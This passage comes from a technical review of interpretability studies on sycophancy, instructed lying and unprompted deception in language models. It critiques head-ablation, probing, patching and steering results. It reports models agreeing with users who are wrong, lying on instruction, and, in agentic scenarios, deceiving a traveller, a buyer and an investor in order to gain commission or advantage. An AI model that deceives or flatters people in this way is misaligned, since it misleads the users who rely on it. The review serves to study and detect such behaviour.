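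Removing the shared heads would increase agreement if they normally reduce it when a claim is false. For example, if a user's request for confirmation added 2 logits in favour of "yes" and the heads subtracted 3 when the claim was false, the total would be −1 and the model would output "no". Without the heads, the total would be +2 and it would output "yes". Pandey's analysis of the words these heads promote fits this explanation. In Gemma, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "none" and "neither", and the other promotes "yep" and "agreed".

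The steady accuracy is harder to explain. If the same heads flag false statements in both tasks, silencing them should also make the model call more false statements true. Pandey infers that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and the model may well have other ways to judge isolated statements. But overall accuracy can stay steady even if the model shifts towards answering "true". A model that judged 60% of true statements and 78% of false ones correctly would score 69% on a balanced test. If silencing changed these figures to 90% and 50%, it would score 70%. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would show whether this happened, as would the rate at which the model agrees with users who are right.

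Pandey also cites Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 50% before and after silencing. The test pairs correct answers with wrong ones, so 50% appears to be chance level, the score of a model that always answers "true". Because the model started at that level, its unchanged accuracy cannot show that silencing left its factual judgement intact. Qwen2.5-32B is a better example because its accuracy started above chance and fell only from 68.5% to 67.5%.

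The table compares silencing heads with directional ablation of the average difference between wrong-opinion and correct-opinion prompts. Pandey silenced the heads by zeroing their output in Gemma and Qwen, and by setting it to its average in Llama. Some rates are calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Agreement with wrong opinions | After silencing the shared heads | After ablating the direction |
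|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28% | 81% | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 10.5% | – | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | 6.5% | 30.5% |

Silencing the heads made Gemma agree more but Qwen3-8B agree less, so in Qwen these heads do not simply suppress agreement.

Another test is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shared heads restrain agreement, even in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey ablated all the model's attention heads and then restored the most important shared ones. With two heads restored, the model agreed with 58% of wrong opinions, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same test. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy. But a model with no other working attention heads is so badly damaged that its choice between "yes" and "no" may reveal little about the intact model.

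### Removing the heads at 70 billion parameters

In the two largest Llama models, silencing the shared heads had no clear effect. The 3.5-point rise in Llama-3.1-70B has a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes the null result to redundancy among the model's components. That is plausible, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the model's heads, but the experiment does not test it, and silencing heads with no important role would give the same result. Silencing progressively larger sets of heads until agreement rose could test the redundancy explanation.

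For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey adds that the low starting rate of agreement left little room for a change. This would explain why agreement did not fall, but under the brake account it should have risen, and it could have risen by up to 96.5 points. Ablating the direction in the same model raised agreement by 27 points.

The positive evidence at this scale comes from that ablation and from patching. Copying the shared heads' activations from correct-opinion runs into wrong-opinion runs closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of run in both models, while copying random heads' activations closed almost none of it. The shared heads carry some of the signal, but 13% is only modest evidence that they are sufficient. Pandey acknowledges that the heads are not necessary at 70 billion parameters, so the claim that models from 2 to 70 billion parameters depend on the same small circuit goes further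 than the evidence.

### What training changes

Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B form a natural experiment because they share a base model but Llama-3.3 has newer post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3, but the number of heads shared between the top 72 for each task fell only from 57 to 51, and the effect of ablating the direction grew from 10.5 to 27 points. Pandey concludes that training masked the circuit without removing it.

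If the heads detect errors, their survival is good news, because a model has to detect its users' errors to correct them. The word "masked" suggests instead that a sycophantic mechanism is still present. The larger effect of the ablation could mean that the newer model relies more on the error signal. Even with the direction removed, the newer model agreed with about 30% of wrong opinions, against roughly 50% for the older model, so training probably also weakened whatever else pushes the model to agree. Meta changed many things between the two releases, so the comparison can't show which changes mattered.

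Pandey ran a more controlled version on two smaller models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies. The 1,000 training pairs rewarded correcting users who were wrong and agreeing with users who were right, so a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A sham version used the same prompts but shuffled which reply counted as better.

Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey then tested whether a probe trained to detect wrong opinions could still detect false statements. The results below are AUROC scores, which measure how well a probe separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

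| Model | Before training | After anti-sycophancy training | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes were smaller than the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal while the readable error signal stays almost the same. Because the signal barely changed under either kind of training, the sham control adds little to this result. The probe also cannot show whether the trained models use the signal differently.

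### Truthfulness or opinion

Chen and colleagues object that heads found by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions probably reflect truthfulness, not opinion. The arithmetic of the contrast supports them. Suppose that a user's opinion adds a signal o to an activation, and that the claim adds w if it is wrong and c if it is correct. The difference between the two prompts is

(o + w) − (o + c) = w − c

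Both users state an opinion, so the opinion signal cancels out. This leaves the difference between a wrong claim and a correct one, which the true-or-false task also measures. Pandey's method could therefore miss the opinion heads entirely, even if they are important.

The interventions also suggest that the two groups of heads do different things. Ablating the opinion heads makes a model agree less, while silencing Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree more. This undermines Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. The result does not undermine the narrower claim that an error signal exists when a user is wrong, because that claim requires only a truthfulness signal.

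A further experiment used matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where no answer is false. Many of the same heads ranked high in five models, but the direction separating agreement from disagreement was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. The shared direction is therefore unlikely to be a general signal for agreeing or disagreeing. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small effects on agreement with opinions, increasing it in some models and reducing it in others. A head's importance ranking is evidently a poor guide to what it carries in a given prompt.

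### Why truth probes miss sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a lie detector trained on ordinary facts mostly misses sycophantic answers, which suggests that these answers do not carry the same error signal as other falsehoods. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic answers was only about 0.55.

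A probe trained on every kind of example at once, including sycophantic answers, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some general truth directions and others that apply only to particular kinds of truth. A probe trained on a narrow set of facts may therefore fail to transfer even when a common signal exists.

Post-training seems to make probes transfer less well to sycophantic answers. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

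Pandey's probes, trained on wrong and correct opinions and tested on false and true statements, did better, scoring 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey argues that probes trained on the whole residual stream pick up details of one task, while a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. But according to Pandey's appendix, the probes behind these scores were also classifiers trained on the whole residual stream, so this argument cannot fully explain why they did better.

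The studies also trained their probes to detect different things. Pandey's probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, and predict whether the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then again with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and favoured an answer. Their probes read the model's reply and predict whether the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. A model could represent the user's claim as false while reading the prompt, yet show no ordinary sign of falsehood while repeating it. This could happen either because the model overrides its recognition of the error or because the user has persuaded it.

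Genadi and colleagues had also found little in common between truth and sycophancy. In Gemma-3-4B, steering attention heads along a direction for truthful answers improved accuracy but did not stop the model from abandoning correct answers when challenged. The truthful and sycophantic directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and 32% of the top heads were the same. A negative similarity fits the idea that sycophancy is partly a departure from truth, but the relationship is weak. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format. A more specific reason may be that the users in Genadi and colleagues' prompts only expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues found that doubt involves largely different heads from a stated answer.

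A direction that tracks truth everywhere may also have little influence on what a model says. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along their general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased it. They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring models but not for controlling them.

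### Whether the signal is present when the model agrees

Showing that a model notices an error and agrees anyway requires finding the error signal in cases where it agrees. Most of Pandey's evidence mixes these with cases where the model resisted. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 96.5% of wrong opinions, so its average activation on those prompts mainly reflects cases where it resisted. The silencing result in Gemma has the same limitation, because the extra agreement came from prompts where the model would otherwise have disagreed.

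In one analysis, Pandey used the logit lens to compare runs in which the model resisted the user with runs in which it agreed, layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two was largest before the final layer and then shrank. Pandey reads this as a correct judgement that later layers override. But a gap of 20 could mean that the resisting runs scored 20 and the agreeing runs 0, or 10 and −10. The average for the agreeing runs alone would be more informative. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. Wang and colleagues found that the right answer never gained a strong lead when a user favoured a wrong one.

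Qwen3-8B provides better evidence, despite its odd response to silencing. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, yet a probe trained on its opinion prompts could separate false statements from true ones. Information about the error was evidently present in the model. But the model scored only 50% when asked directly whether statements were true, so it may not have been able to use that information in either task.

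Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones, using only questions the model could answer correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two were almost identical in early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected its agreement with true ones. The model therefore processes the two kinds of agreement differently, even though both consist of repeating the user's claim. However, without steering it almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions, so the result is better evidence that the model can distinguish the two cases than of what happens when it agrees with a false claim without steering.

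Once a model has given in, the right answer may be hard to read from its activations. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe to read the correct option from Llama-3.1-8B without pressure to change its answer, then applied the same probe under pressure. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 39.8% with one insistent user and 18.8% with arguments from three other models, where chance is 25%. A last-layer probe mostly reads the answer the model is about to give, so this result does not rule out an error signal in earlier layers. But it counts against the idea that the right answer remains intact alongside the wrong one.

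"Registers" is therefore safest to read as meaning that the activations carry information about whether the user is right, and that in some models removing this difference in activations changes how often the model agrees. It does not mean that the model believes one thing and says another, and Pandey also disclaims any conclusion about conscious knowledge or intent. A stronger test would take only runs in which the model agreed with a mistake, measure the error signal in each, and increase it to the level found in runs where the model resisted. If the model then corrected the user, a weak signal would explain the agreement better than the model overriding a strong one.

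A third possibility is that the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models followed false claims from apparently reliable sources more often than false claims from users. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to please. However, both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness counted, and a habit of agreeing could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

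If over-updating is the problem, suppressing agreement may also make models reject valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a reliable source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Shapira and colleagues then disabled 1,000 weights in each of two open models, chosen only for their role in sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

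## Tests of whether truth representations drive instructed lies

Instructed lies allow a cleaner experiment than sycophancy, where it is hard to tell whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user noticed the mistake. The researcher asks the model whether a statement is true, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. The statement stays the same, so any systematic difference between the two runs comes from the instruction. The honest run also shows whether the model can answer the question correctly.

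True-or-false questions also make it possible to tell whether a model uses information about which statements are true when it lies. A model without that information would be right about half the time, whatever its instructions, so a model that is right only 5% of the time must be using it. Open questions don't allow this inference, because a model told to lie about the capital of Australia could name a city at random and nearly always be wrong.

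Models do not always follow instructions to lie, as Tiwari and colleagues found with Gemma. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, instructed seven open models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, accuracy fell from 97% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction and stayed at 92%, while Gemma-2-2B scored 49%, about the same as guessing. Experiments on lying therefore need a model that reliably follows the instruction, or researchers have to discard the runs in which it didn't.

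The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model represents whether a statement is true. The second is that it uses this representation to produce the lie, so changing the representation would change the lie. The third concerns patches from honest runs that make the model answer honestly when it was instructed to lie. These patches may only carry over the instruction to be honest, after which the model answers honestly in its usual way.

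### Directions that flip true-or-false judgements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth in three Llama-2 models, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and copied in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", making the statement true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, copying affected the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token, where the model is about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement are the best candidates for a truth representation, because the model has by then read the whole claim but has not yet been asked whether it is true.

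Marks and Tegmark used activations at the end of each statement to compute the difference-in-means direction from false statements to true ones. They added this direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They normalised the effect as in the patching example in the first section, but used the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A score of 1 therefore means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones or, when the direction was subtracted, labelled true statements false as confidently as it normally did false ones. The table shows how directions computed from other material affected statements about Spanish vocabulary.

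| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The results in the first two rows are strong because a direction learned from cities or numbers changed judgements about vocabulary. How the direction was found also mattered. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but its direction from the cities data scored only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model.

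The direction in the last row came from text that made no factual claims, yet it worked nearly as well as the "larger than" direction at making false statements seem true. This weakens the case that these directions act on truth specifically. In the vocabulary statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so making a statement seem more plausible would look much like making it seem true. In the negated versions ("does not mean"), the correlation was −0.89, so running the intervention on those would show which property the direction changes.

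Probing gives better evidence that the models represent more than plausibility. Probes trained on the nonfactual text did worse than chance on some sets of statements in which the true statements were less probable than the false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a representation would develop because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps a model predict text. A model may need more than one direction to represent truth, however. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

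These experiments support the first claim and suggest that honest judgements depend on the representation. They do not test lies. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude falsehoods that a prompt asks for, which they class as compliance.

### Copying honest activations into a lying run

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used patching to study instructed lies in Llama-2-70B-chat. They used statements on six topics and kept only those that a smaller Llama model judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. They told the model to be honest in one system prompt and to lie in others. When told to lie, the model favoured "False" as its first word because it tended to write filler before "True". The researchers therefore began each reply for it with text such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as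 the next token.

They copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%. To find out which of the 320 heads in these layers mattered, they patched all but one, leaving out each head in turn, and tested this on 50 statements. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the omitted heads. Patching just those 46, which are 0.9% of the model's heads, worked better than patching all 320 and raised accuracy on the full set of facts to 83%. Some of the other heads may work against the effect.

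The table shows the accuracy for the pair of prompts used to select the heads. The selection used only scientific facts.

| Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
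| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |

For elements and inventions, the patch stopped the consistent lying but left the model no better than chance. Results also varied with prompt wording. With another lying prompt and a different opening to the reply, patching the same 46 heads restored accuracy to between 89% and 99% on every topic. With a prompt that asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", copying the heads' activations from the lying run into the honest run did not reliably make the model lie, and accuracy stayed at 63% or higher on every topic.

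Most of the effect comes from patching positions before the final token. On scientific facts, patching only the last position raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching the last 10 raised it to 35% and the last 15 to 70%. The fixed opening of the reply takes up about a dozen tokens, so the jump between 10 and 15 positions occurs roughly where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The attention layers before layer 40 add little or nothing directly to the scores for "True" and "False". The patch therefore changes something that later layers use, rather than inserting the answer directly.

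Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on the heads' outputs at the last token. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on honest runs could also tell true statements from false ones in lying runs. In later layers, some probes' accuracy on lying runs fell to 10%. A two-way probe that is wrong 90% of the time is still informative, because reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23. They acknowledge that the signal that flips could instead represent the intention to lie or the answer the model is about to give.

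An erasure experiment in the paper's appendix tests the second claim more directly. If the lying model uses information about which statements are true to answer incorrectly, removing that information should raise its accuracy towards 50%, just as it should lower the honest model's accuracy. Campbell and colleagues erased linear information about truth from the last 15 positions, again five layers at a time. Accuracy changed noticeably for only a few ranges of layers, especially 19 to 23 and 25 to 29, which suggests that the model uses truth information there. But the method uses each statement's correct label to decide what to remove, so the edit itself depends on the right answer. The researchers also left earlier positions untouched.

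### Removing the heads that lying needs

Two years later, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lies in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by deleting components instead of copying them. They asked factual questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia, and added an order to lie. They defined

P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer, given the order to lie)

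P(hallucination) = 1 − P(correct answer, with no such order)

In one example, the logit lens showed the correct answer, "Canberra", in the late layers at the question mark. At the chat template tokens that follow, it showed false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model finally answered "Melbourne". Zeroing MLP outputs at the template tokens, in blocks of five layers among the first 15, often made the model tell the truth. Zeroing them had much less effect when the model had not been told to lie. Blocking attention at different layers suggested that the template tokens collect information about the question's subject around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and that the last token then reads the result around layer 13.

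The researchers then searched for heads whose removal reduced lying. They zeroed each head in turn, selected the one with the largest effect, then looked for the best second head to zero with it, and so on. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when not told to lie and falsely when told to. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced P(lying) to about the level of P(hallucination). Some reduction was expected, because the search selected heads for lowering P(lying). The researchers also report that the effect carried over to longer answers. In their example, the model had invented a career for Jeff Bezos as a cook, but described him accurately after they zeroed 20 heads.

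The model gave correct answers after the 12 heads were deleted. If those heads had supplied the facts, deleting them should have left the model guessing. The heads seem to be needed for following the instruction to lie, while the facts reach the output by some other route.

Huan and colleagues also steered the model along a direction that separated prompts asking for lies from prompts asking for the truth. Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% even though the model was told to lie, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. Since the two sets of prompts differ in what they ask for, the direction may represent the instruction rather than the truth of any statement. Steering towards honesty at the same strength lowered the model's MMLU score from 61.3% to 59.7%.

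### How the factuality direction turns

The reversed probes in Llama-2 suggested that a lying model changes how it represents truth from one layer to the next. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured this change, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they computed the same kind of true-minus-false direction separately for honest and lying runs, and called it the factuality direction. The two directions pointed the same way in early layers, began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular and ended up nearly opposite.

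To summarise this rotation in one number, they took the cosine similarity c between the two directions at each layer and found the largest drop from a layer i in the first half of the model to a layer j in the second half:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

If the similarity falls from 0.95 to −0.50, for example, r is 1.45, about the average found for lying. The highest possible r is 2.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the heads that cause lying also cause the rotation. They replaced heads' outputs in honest runs with their average outputs in lying runs, using 20 lying prompts, and measured how far the answer moved towards the false one. They also measured r between the honest run and its patched version, and divided it by the original value:

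normalised rotation change = r(honest, patched) / r(honest, lying)

A value of 0 means the patch caused no rotation, and 1 means it caused as much rotation as a real instruction to lie. If r were 1.45 for lying and 0.87 after a patch, the value would be 0.6.

Most heads had little or no effect on the answer. The few that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15, which fits the layers that Huan and colleagues identified in the same model. As Yang and colleagues patched more of the strongest heads together, up to 30, the rotation and the effect on the answer both increased. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either. So the heads that cause lying also produce the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

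A simple calculation shows why this caution is justified. Suppose that the difference between true and false statements has two parts at right angles to each other: t, which tracks the truth, and a, which tracks the model's coming answer. In an honest run, the difference is t + a. In a lying run, the truth is the same but the answers are reversed, so the difference is t − a. The cosine similarity between the two is

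(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

The similarity is 0.8 when t has length 3 and a has length 1, 0 when their lengths are equal, and −0.8 when t has length 1 and a has length 3. The measured direction turns smoothly, although t and a keep fixed directions, because the answer takes up a growing share of the activation. Any head that changes the answer would then also change the late layers' direction, so the two effects would rise together under almost any mechanism of lying.

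The rotation is also not specific to lying, since it appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right of a person sitting across the table (average r = 1.40). For instructed sycophancy, r averaged 1.16, but shuffling the true and false labels often gave values at least as large (p = 0.63). Pandey, however, found that individual heads' effects on sycophancy were correlated with their effects on what that study calls lying. Because r is based on the largest drop, noise alone can push it well above zero. A high r is therefore weak evidence of rotation unless it exceeds the values obtained with shuffled labels.

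### A correctness direction with no comparable effect

If models represent truth along a direction, shifting their activations along it might make their answers more accurate. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei trained a probe to predict, before the model began its reply, whether it would answer a factual question correctly. Kazei then shifted the model's activations once along the probe's direction, at the last token of the prompt.

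The direction had no clear effect on accuracy. Of 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, 17% became correct under the strongest push along the direction, and the same share did under the strongest push against it. Of 30 questions it had answered correctly, 80% to 83% stayed correct under the same two pushes. If the direction represented correctness, reversing its sign should have reversed its effect. Most of the new correct answers came from five questions on which the model seems to have already been close to the right answer.

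By contrast, pushing the same model's activations along the refusal direction raised the share of replies opening with refusal words from 10% to 97% on questions it had answered wrongly, although only 30% became full refusals. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without intervening on the activations, led to full refusals in 37% of cases. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the model's reply opens and not its factual knowledge. A refusal requires only a stock phrase, but a correct answer requires a specific fact, which a single direction cannot supply.

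This null result is compatible with the experiments on true-or-false judgements. Marks and Tegmark's direction concerned whether a given statement was true, and the model had only two possible verdicts. Kazei's direction concerned whether the model's own answer would be right, and the wrong answers were mostly errors, not lies. The correctness probe was also weak, with 82.4% accuracy against 80.0% for a classifier that saw only features of the question, including a label for its expected difficulty. The probe had a much larger advantage in Llama 3.2 3B on another set of questions (24.9 points, against 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B), but Kazei did not test the correctness direction's causal effect there. The result gives reason not to treat a truth direction as a general control for accuracy, but it does not show how models lie about facts they know.

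### Separating the instruction from the truth

Patching between an honest and a lying run of the same statement cannot show how the lie depends on the statement's truth. The statement has the same truth value in both runs, so copying an activation that represents only that value would change nothing. If a patch changes the answer, it must have carried something that differs between the runs, such as the instruction or the planned answer.

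Patching in activations from other statements would distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model instructed to lie is judging a true statement, so it answers "False". The table shows what it should answer after a patch, depending on what the copied activations encode.

| What the activations carry | From an honest run on another true statement | From an honest run on a false statement | From a lying run on a false statement |
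|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | True | True | False |
| The statement's truth, before the instruction takes effect | False | True | True |
| The planned answer | True | False | True |

Each possibility predicts a different row, so running all three patches could distinguish them. Real activations may carry a mixture, which would make the results less clear. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a related control for uninstructed lies, copying in activations from unrelated deceptive runs to check whether the source has to be honest.

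The experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to this test for instructed lies. They patched in activations averaged over many lying runs. If those runs included about as many true statements as false ones, averaging would largely cancel out both the truth of each statement and the answer to it, leaving what lying runs have in common. The patch still pushed honest runs towards false answers, so the heads probably carry the instruction to lie. The deletions by Huan and colleagues support the same conclusion. The third claim is therefore the most likely explanation of the head-patching results, although the heads could also carry other information.

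Accuracy far below chance shows that a lying model uses some information about the truth, and the erasure experiment suggests roughly where. Neither result shows that the model uses the truth directions that researchers have found. A direct test would push a false statement's activations towards "true" along Marks and Tegmark's direction, in both an honest and a lying run. If the model works out the truth first and then applies the instruction, the honest answer should change from "False" to "True" and the lie from "True" to "False". If the direction merely promotes the word "True", the push should make "True" more likely in both runs. None of these studies reports that test.

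## Tests on deception that the model was not told to commit

When a model is told to lie, researchers can patch activations from an honest run that differs only in the instruction. Strategic deception has no matching run of this kind, because removing the model's goal changes the whole task as well as the honesty of the answer. The deception can also span many sentences. Reasoning models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer, and a plan to mislead may form anywhere in it.

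It is also harder to justify labeling a response deceptive when the model was not told to deceive. Suppose a model guiding someone through a maze recommends a longer route. It may be trying to prolong a paid job, or it may have misread the map. To call the advice deceptive, experimenters have to assume what the model was trying to do, and they usually base that assumption on the incentives they wrote into the prompt.

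### Finding the sentence where a model commits

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an honest answer on one run and a deceptive answer on the next. In *The Point of No Return* (May 2026), Merrill and Srivastava used this randomness to get honest runs that matched the deceptive ones. They put four open reasoning models into five scenarios. The model plays a card game in which a player places cards face down and announces their rank, or acts as a maze guide who earns more if the traveller takes longer, a financial adviser who earns commission, a car seller who knows of hidden defects, or a job candidate who can invent a rival offer. None of the prompts orders the model to deceive. Because the researchers know the full state of each scenario, they can label every action with a fixed rule. For example, the adviser deceives if it recommends the product with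 the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility.

To find where a deceptive trace turned, the researchers froze it after a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations from there. If p(k) is the share of continuations after sentence k that end in deception, the effect of that sentence is

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

If 15 of 50 continuations deceive before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it, Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The researchers called any sentence with Δ above 0.3 a deceptive commitment juncture. This threshold is about three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce such a jump at any one sentence. To save computing time, they first searched for a point where more than half of the continuations deceived, then concentrated on the stretch where the deception rate rose most steeply.

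People can usually see in the text where the model turns toward deception. Most crowd workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpts stopped just before that point, and in 78.7% when the excerpts included it. In one trace, the model weighed both sides before concluding that the adviser "should recommend Option 2", the high-commission product.

Many deceptive traces had no such turning point. The share with one ranged from 58.2% in R1-Distill Qwen-7B to 16.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In the rest, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start. The patching results apply only to traces with a turning point, which were a minority in three of the four models.

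### Patching the commitment sentence

The researchers paired each deceptive sentence with an honest continuation sampled from the same point. The two runs share the prompt, the incentives and all earlier reasoning, but their next sentences differ in wording as well as honesty.

The researchers ranked attention heads by attribution patching, which estimates what a patch would do without running it. For each head, the estimate is

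effect ≈ sum over tokens of (honest activation − deceptive activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score for the deceptive sentence changes as the head's activation changes. The researchers then actually patched the top-ranked heads, replacing their activations with the honest ones at every token of the sentence. They doubled the number of heads until the patch at least halved the sentence's average probability per token in the card game. This took 8 of the 1,024 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B and 128 of 1,536 in GPT-OSS-20B. They tested these same sets on new card games and in the other scenarios.

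Each of the four controls changed the same number of heads. Two used other heads chosen at random, one from the whole model and one from the same layers. The third replaced the selected heads' activations with an average over ten deceptive sentences from unrelated traces. The fourth added an average deceptive-minus-honest difference to the selected heads. The table shows the percentage fall in the deceptive sentence's probability per token, first in the card game and then averaged over the other scenarios (three for Qwen-7B, four for the other models).

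| Model | Selected heads, honest activations | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Unrelated deceptive activations | Deceptive difference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6 / 52.8 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 6.3 / 10.8 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2 / 48.2 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5 / 30.7 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
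| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 / 77.3 | 27.9 / 28.8 | 25.2 / 31.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

The selected heads had a much larger effect than random ones, even in scenarios not used to select them. Heads selected using a card game also had an effect when the model was selling a car or negotiating a salary, which is hard to explain if they carry only card-game vocabulary.

Copying in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, as a control, should not make a model less deceptive, yet it also lowered the original deceptive sentence's probability, by about a third in three models and by 67.1% in GPT-OSS-20B. Merrill and Srivastava point out that their score measures the probability of one exact sentence, so activations from any other sentence disturb it. Using an honest source instead increased the reduction by only about 8 points in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 19 to 34 points in the two Qwen models.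 The evidence for a signal specific to honesty is therefore good in the Qwen models but weak in GPT-OSS-20B. A closer control would copy activations from a different deceptive sentence sampled at the same point, so that only the honesty of the source differed.

The score is also weak evidence about behaviour. Halving the probability of each token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model can still deceive in other words. The researchers therefore ran a steering test on R1-Distill Qwen-7B. They averaged the honest-minus-deceptive difference at the selected heads in the card game and added twice that amount while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. They steered at ten points per scenario where deception was likely, then let the model finish and applied the scenario's rule to the result. Deception fell in every scenario, and from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The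 researchers regard this as a lower bound on the effect, since the model could return to deceiving once the steering stopped. The measured effect is still modest and comes from one model, and it is the study's only direct evidence that these heads change the model's final behaviour.

### Steering feigned harmful answers

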